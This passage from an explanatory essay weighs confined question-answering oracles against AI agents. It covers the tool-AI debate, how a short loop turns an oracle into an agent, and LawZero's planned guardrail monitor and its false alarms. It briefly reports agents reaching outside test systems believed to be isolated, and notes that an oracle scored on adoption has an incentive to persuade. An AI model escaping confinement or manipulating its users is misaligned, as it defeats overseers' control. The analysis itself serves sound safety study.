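Neither confinement nor honesty prevents all of these harms, so people also have to choose their questions carefully. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend specific questions with answers that people can check and understand, and whose effects they can reverse. They prefer predictions to plans, and would publish the questions in advance. The table applies these rules to two requests, one for a more fuel-efficient bulldozer and one for a better way to organise a country's economy.

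| Rule | A better bulldozer | A better economy |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Litres of fuel per tonne of earth moved | People disagree about what "better" means |
| Checkable | Engineers can build one and measure it | Results take years, and there is no identical country for comparison |
| Reversible | The company can scrap a prototype | Closed factories and lost skills are hard to bring back |
| Understandable | A mechanical engineer can follow the design | Nobody can trace all the effects |
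| A prediction, not a plan | The fuel use of three given designs | The effect of one tax change on employment |
| Published in advance | Rivals learn what the company is working on | Citizens can object, but lobbyists can also prepare |

The bulldozer does well on nearly every rule, but its safety depends on the tests. A month of trials would not reveal a fault that appears only after five years of cold winters. By then the company might have sold 10,000 machines, and scrapping them would cost far more than scrapping a prototype. Engineers could reduce this risk by asking for changes to one part at a time and testing each part until it breaks.

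The economic question fails on every count as it stands, but a government could ask part of it. It might ask how many jobs would be lost over two years if one tax rose slightly. It could then try the change in one region and repeal it if the forecast proved badly wrong. Publishing the forecast could change what employers do, as with the bank run, so the government would have to ask for a self-consistent forecast or keep the answer private until the trial ended.

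These rules protect people mainly from wrong or misleading answers. They are much less useful against dangerous knowledge, because a poisoner's question can be specific and its answer easy to check and understand. Only the rule about reversibility would clearly exclude such a question, and a poisoner wouldn't follow it, so someone other than the person asking has to apply the rules. Publishing the questions helps with this and also makes it harder for owners to use an oracle secretly for their own benefit. But a published question can be an attention hazard. A government that announced it was asking how an attacker might poison a reservoir would give the idea to anyone who hadn't thought of it.

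Predictions aren't always much safer than plans. Someone who asks for a forecast of every option and picks the best has used the oracle to make a plan. This can go wrong even if the oracle is honest. Suppose the water company asks about 1,000 repair schedules that would all reduce leakage equally, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the schedule with the best forecast will seem about 6.5 points better than it is, because the company has picked the one with the largest error in its favor. With ten schedules, the overestimate is about 3 points. The company would do better to compare a few options that its own engineers understand, but then the oracle couldn't find one that nobody has thought of.

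The rules limit an oracle most where it could be most valuable. Armstrong suggests a very strict version, in which operators ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, and check a sample of the answers. An oracle used this way could save years of work but would never tell people anything they couldn't have worked out themselves. Requiring only that people can check an answer is less restrictive, since a good bulldozer design, for example, may be hard to find but easy to test. This rule still excludes most long-term questions about society.

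Refusing to ask an oracle a question because the answer is hard to check also has risks, since somebody will usually have to decide without it. A water company can check an oracle's answer about where its pipes are leaking by digging. If the company decides that a fifty-year reservoir plan is too hard to check, its own planners will have to write one, and nobody will be able to check their plan for fifty years.

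## Do question-answering systems stay question-answering systems?

An oracle keeps its safety advantages only while people use it just to answer questions. If its owners could save money by acting on its answers automatically, or if a system that acts also learns more, they have a lasting incentive to let it act. People were already arguing in 2012 about whether owners would follow that incentive, long before anyone had a general question-answering system with which to find out.

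### The argument over tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky worked for, for assuming that any general AI would be an agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his argument. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent differ by only one instruction. Both use a data set to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then displays that action and the reasoning behind it, while the agent carries it out.

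Another post, *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking such a program to prevent human suffering. The program finds two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a tool would only list it, and no user would choose it.

Karnofsky expected general AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could be used that way. He also thought a tool would need no box, since it would have no aims to restrain. His tool takes its data set, D, as fixed, as an oracle with a fixed data store does. If more data would help, it explains what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. But he also expected developers to let the tool gather some data by itself, and to drop steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Each change is sensible, but enough of them would turn the tool into an agent, at least for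 gathering data.

Yudkowsky replied that "show people a plan" is simple to say in English but hard to implement. A route planner can't examine every route across a country, so it needs shortcuts for deciding which ones to consider. A system asked for a cancer treatment would face a vastly larger search, and to beat human researchers it would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would do all of this planning before displaying anything. Displaying the result is also hard. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its full reason was a tree of billions of move sequences, which no player could read.

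Yudkowsky argued that building a tool safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, though he didn't claim that a tool was impossible or even a bad idea. He also thought Karnofsky was wrong about software. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that ask for approval because the requests draw their attention.

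A commenter on Karnofsky's objection found a further difficulty in the word "maximise". The program could score a plan in two ways:

V₁(A) = E(benefit | people carry out A)

V₂(A) = E(benefit | the program displays A)

Suppose one plan would cut a water company's leakage by 30 per cent but has only a 40 per cent chance of being adopted, while another would cut it by 20 per cent and has a 90 per cent chance. The first rule picks the first plan because it would cut leakage more if adopted. The second rule picks the second plan because its expected cut is larger, at 18 per cent (0.9 × 20) against 12 per cent (0.4 × 30). That may be sensible in practice, but the second rule also rewards any wording that makes adoption more likely, so a tool built on it has an incentive to persuade.

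### Making an agent from an oracle

A few lines of ordinary software can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. Let g be a goal written in plain words and h a record of what has happened so far.

1. The program sends g and h to the oracle and asks what to do next.
2. The oracle replies with an action, a.
3. The program carries out a, for example by opening a valve.
4. The program reads the result from a sensor, adds it and a to h, and returns to the first step.

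The program carries the project from one run to the next, as the engineer did by turning the valve named in each answer and typing in the new pressure, so resetting the oracle doesn't stop the project. Locking the corpus doesn't stop it either, because each question brings in fresh data. Restricting the oracle to short answers also fails, because a valve number is enough to act on.

An oracle that gives only probabilities will also do. The program lists the possible actions, asks how likely each one is to achieve g, and takes the best:

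a = argmax P(g | h, do(a)).

With 20 possible actions and 100 steps, this takes 2,000 questions. A system that answered one a second would finish in about half an hour.

The Scaffold that Bengio and colleagues would put around their Predictor could run a loop of this kind. An agent built this way has one advantage over a system trained to act, because its goal is a line of text that an inspector can find. But anyone with access can also easily replace that line.

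Most agents built on language models have the same structure. The model produces only text, some of which is commands, and the surrounding software runs the commands and feeds back the results. Another commenter on Karnofsky's objection had expected something like this. He noted that people already had both search engines and robots that cleaned the living room, and argued that anyone who could build a general tool could also build a general agent, and that demand for agents would not fall.

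### Gwern's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, makes the fullest argument that tools would lose to agents. The argument is partly economic. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if human review takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If people account for half the delay in a trading decision, a better algorithm can at most double the speed, while a rival that removes the people doesn't face that limit.

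Reviewers also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, the person at first improved the team's results by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

How much this matters depends on the job. If the water company's oracle takes ten minutes, the engineers take twenty to read its answer and a crew then digs for two days, removing the engineers would save less than one per cent of the time. The harm from errors also varies. Readers who treated an oracle as people treated ChatGPT in the experiment with reasoning questions would reject 69 right answers to stop 10 wrong ones. That is worth doing only if acting on a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as ignoring a right one. A wrong answer about a valve that supplies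 a hospital could easily do that much harm, but a bad film recommendation doesn't.

The more original part of Gwern's argument is that a system can learn from much less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a type of pipe bursts above some unknown pressure between 0 and 1,000 units. An engineer who tests each new sample halfway between the highest pressure known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe will find the limit to within a unit after ten tests. An engineer who only has records of tests at random pressures would need a thousand or more to be as precise. For simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε with random data, but to log(1/ε) with chosen data.

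Some skills hardly appear in passive data. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection would have no example of one to learn from. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work don't show what happens after one. A tool trained on those records may fail badly as soon as it leaves routine use.

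Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing except answer. This holds if the agent has learned when not to act and performance is all that counts. A buyer who also cares about the worst thing a system could do has a reason to prefer one that can't do it.

Gwern's broad definition of action weakens this argument when it is applied to oracles. His examples include choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which training examples to study and which experiments to run. Of these, only some experiments require contact with the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. This self-play took place entirely inside computers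 and could have been done in a sealed room. The learning argument is therefore strong against a system that studies only a fixed collection of human records, but much weaker against a confined system that can practise.

Gwern predicted that buyers would systematically prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. He thought that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but that the pressure would always be there.

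### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that the pressure would lead developers to build many task-focused systems instead of one general agent. He pointed out that customers want a translation, a diagnosis or a spacecraft design, and that none of these jobs requires every ability an AI could have. He expected some of the systems to help develop new ones, until together they could do anything a general agent could and nobody had a compelling practical reason to build one. Separate components are also easier to test, and developers can set some of them to look for faults in others.

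Drexler's services go beyond pure question-answering. They include self-driving cars, which act, and he agreed with Gwern that the need for speed would put machines in control of missile defence and high-frequency trading. He disagreed about high-stakes decisions with long deadlines. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a government choosing a strategy over several months loses very little by making the choice itself. For scoring advice, Drexler favoured the first of the two rules, which estimates a plan's results assuming people adopt it. He admitted that competition might still reward systems whose advice was merely appealing.

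He didn't expect confinement to last. One of his section headings is "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", and he thought someone would probably build general agents too unless others prevented it.

### What developers built

General AI first reached the public as something close to Karnofsky's tool AI. In 2022, ChatGPT only replied in text. Nobody had written a utility function for it, and it could discuss almost any subject, so Karnofsky was right that general ability didn't have to arrive as an agent.

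Question-answering systems didn't stay in that form for long. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser for a customer, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs on its user's computer. By 2026 some agents were capable enough to reach outside systems from tests their developers had believed were isolated.

These events fit Gwern's prediction about the direction of the pressure, but they don't measure how much ordinary use has moved from answers to actions. A very large number of people still use these systems for conversation. Be Giant cites an OpenAI estimate that, in 2025, more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed possible signs of serious self-harm. They were presumably a small fraction of the people using it to talk.

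Trial-and-error training has become central to the best systems, as Gwern expected, but two of the three kinds Bengio describes also work on a model that only answers questions. So oracles could also get some of the benefit Gwern credited to agency.

Drexler wrongly expected AI to take the form of specialised systems. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. He accepted in 2023 that this weakened part of his argument and that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. He was more accurate about how AI would be used, since companies mostly sell these models for limited tasks. His prediction that people would keep strategic decisions for themselves is difficult to test, because an executive who approves whatever the system suggests retains only formal authority.

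### Where answering is enough

A system that only answers questions can compete when the information it needs already exists and speed isn't critical. The table applies this to several jobs.

| Job | What acting would add | A sealed oracle's position |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | Almost nothing | Competitive |
| Proving a stated theorem | Repeated attempts against a proof checker | Competitive if the checker is inside the box |
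| Comparing fifty-year reservoir plans | Speed that nobody needs | Competitive as an adviser |
| Finding a main that burst this morning | Today's pressure readings | Weak until someone supplies the readings |
| Developing a drug | Results from patients | Can pick candidates but can't replace the trial |
| Controlling a sudden pressure surge | A response within seconds | Useless |

The theorem shows how a builder can recover some of what the system loses through confinement. A calculator, a proof checker or a simulator of the pipe network lets the system try things and see what happens without connecting to the outside. This works if the rules inside the box match those outside. They match perfectly for chess and arithmetic, fairly well for water in pipes, and badly for people.

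When the task is finding a drug, the fixed data store causes a delay. An oracle could rank 10,000 chemical structures using old trials, doctors could test the best few, and the results could go into the next version of the store. An agent that ran an automated laboratory and picked each experiment after seeing the last result would get through many more rounds in the same time. Whether that speed justifies using an agent depends on how long each round takes. If each round is a two-year trial in patients, having a person spend an afternoon approving the next one adds little delay.

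### Other people's systems

Even if one developer keeps its oracle confined, that does not protect against an unconfined system built elsewhere. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection thought this made the whole debate over tools a distraction, because people would build agents as soon as they could. Another replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread lasting radiation, although it has been conceivable for decades. But he conceded that such weapons need huge facilities and political will, whereas an agent might need only powerful computers and the knowledge to build it.

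Present AI falls somewhere between the two. Training a leading model takes data centres that a government could find and inspect, but the four-step loop that turns a finished model into an agent runs on an ordinary computer. Rules about training are therefore much easier to enforce than rules about use. A rule that only oracles may be sold would be hard to check, because the software that turns a model into an agent is often the customer's own.

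The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to keep its systems confined. If thirty developers each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping their systems confined in any given year, and their lapses were independent, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 26 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent over five years. The figures are invented, but they show why good behaviour by each developer isn't enough to prevent a lapse.

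Karnofsky's answer was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring well-known safety advice, and would ignore a theory of safe agents too. An agreement among developers would also help, since the main drawback of restraint is losing business to less careful rivals. The agreement would have to include nearly everyone, and each party would need some way to check on the others.

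Drexler would rather prepare defences by using advanced AI services to invent attacks and design protection against them. Defenders would then put the protection in place, with far greater resources, before any hostile agent exists. This could make a world with some dangerous agents survivable, though it assumes the defenders get the best systems first and use the time well.

Some researchers see a confined oracle as something to use during a short lead over rivals. If its owners had a six-month lead, they would have to learn in that time how to make the world safe from the systems that came next. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to ask only specific questions whose answers people can check. The owners would be asking hurried questions about strategy, politics and the design of other AI systems, the subjects on which a wrong or manipulative answer is hardest to detect.

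### A predictor that watches agents

LawZero accepts that other people will build agents and is trying to make a non-agentic system that is useful to them. Its planned guardrail would check the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini. According to Be Giant, the aim is to give control to those who use and deploy AI rather than to the few companies that build it. A hospital, for example, could in principle install the guardrail without the agreement of the company that makes its agent.

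This also answers part of Gwern's economic argument, because an automatic check can take a fraction of a second where a human reviewer takes minutes. But false alarms could bring the delay back. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 would be harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one blocked action in a hundred would have done any harm. A company in a hurry might well switch the guardrail off. People who want an agent to do harm would never install it voluntarily, so a law would have to require it.

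At the end of 2026 LawZero was still small and had no product. Mila, Quebec's AI institute, incubated it, and it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. That would pay for a good research group but is far less than a leading developer spends on computing. The July 2026 paper on the Predictor has sixteen authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. Most of the others are from Arb Research, a research consultancy, with one each from Berkeley and Oxford. The Berkeley author, Michael Cohen, earlier led the work on BoMAI.

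Be Giant's article is an excerpt from a book promoting Canadian ideas, and its claim that 2027 will show AI "can be put under human control" is a hope. The paper contains a theorem but no experiments, so nobody outside LawZero yet knows how many harmful actions the guardrail would catch or how many harmless ones it would stop. If the first demonstration happens in 2027 as planned, it will have to deal with agents that companies have already been using for two years.
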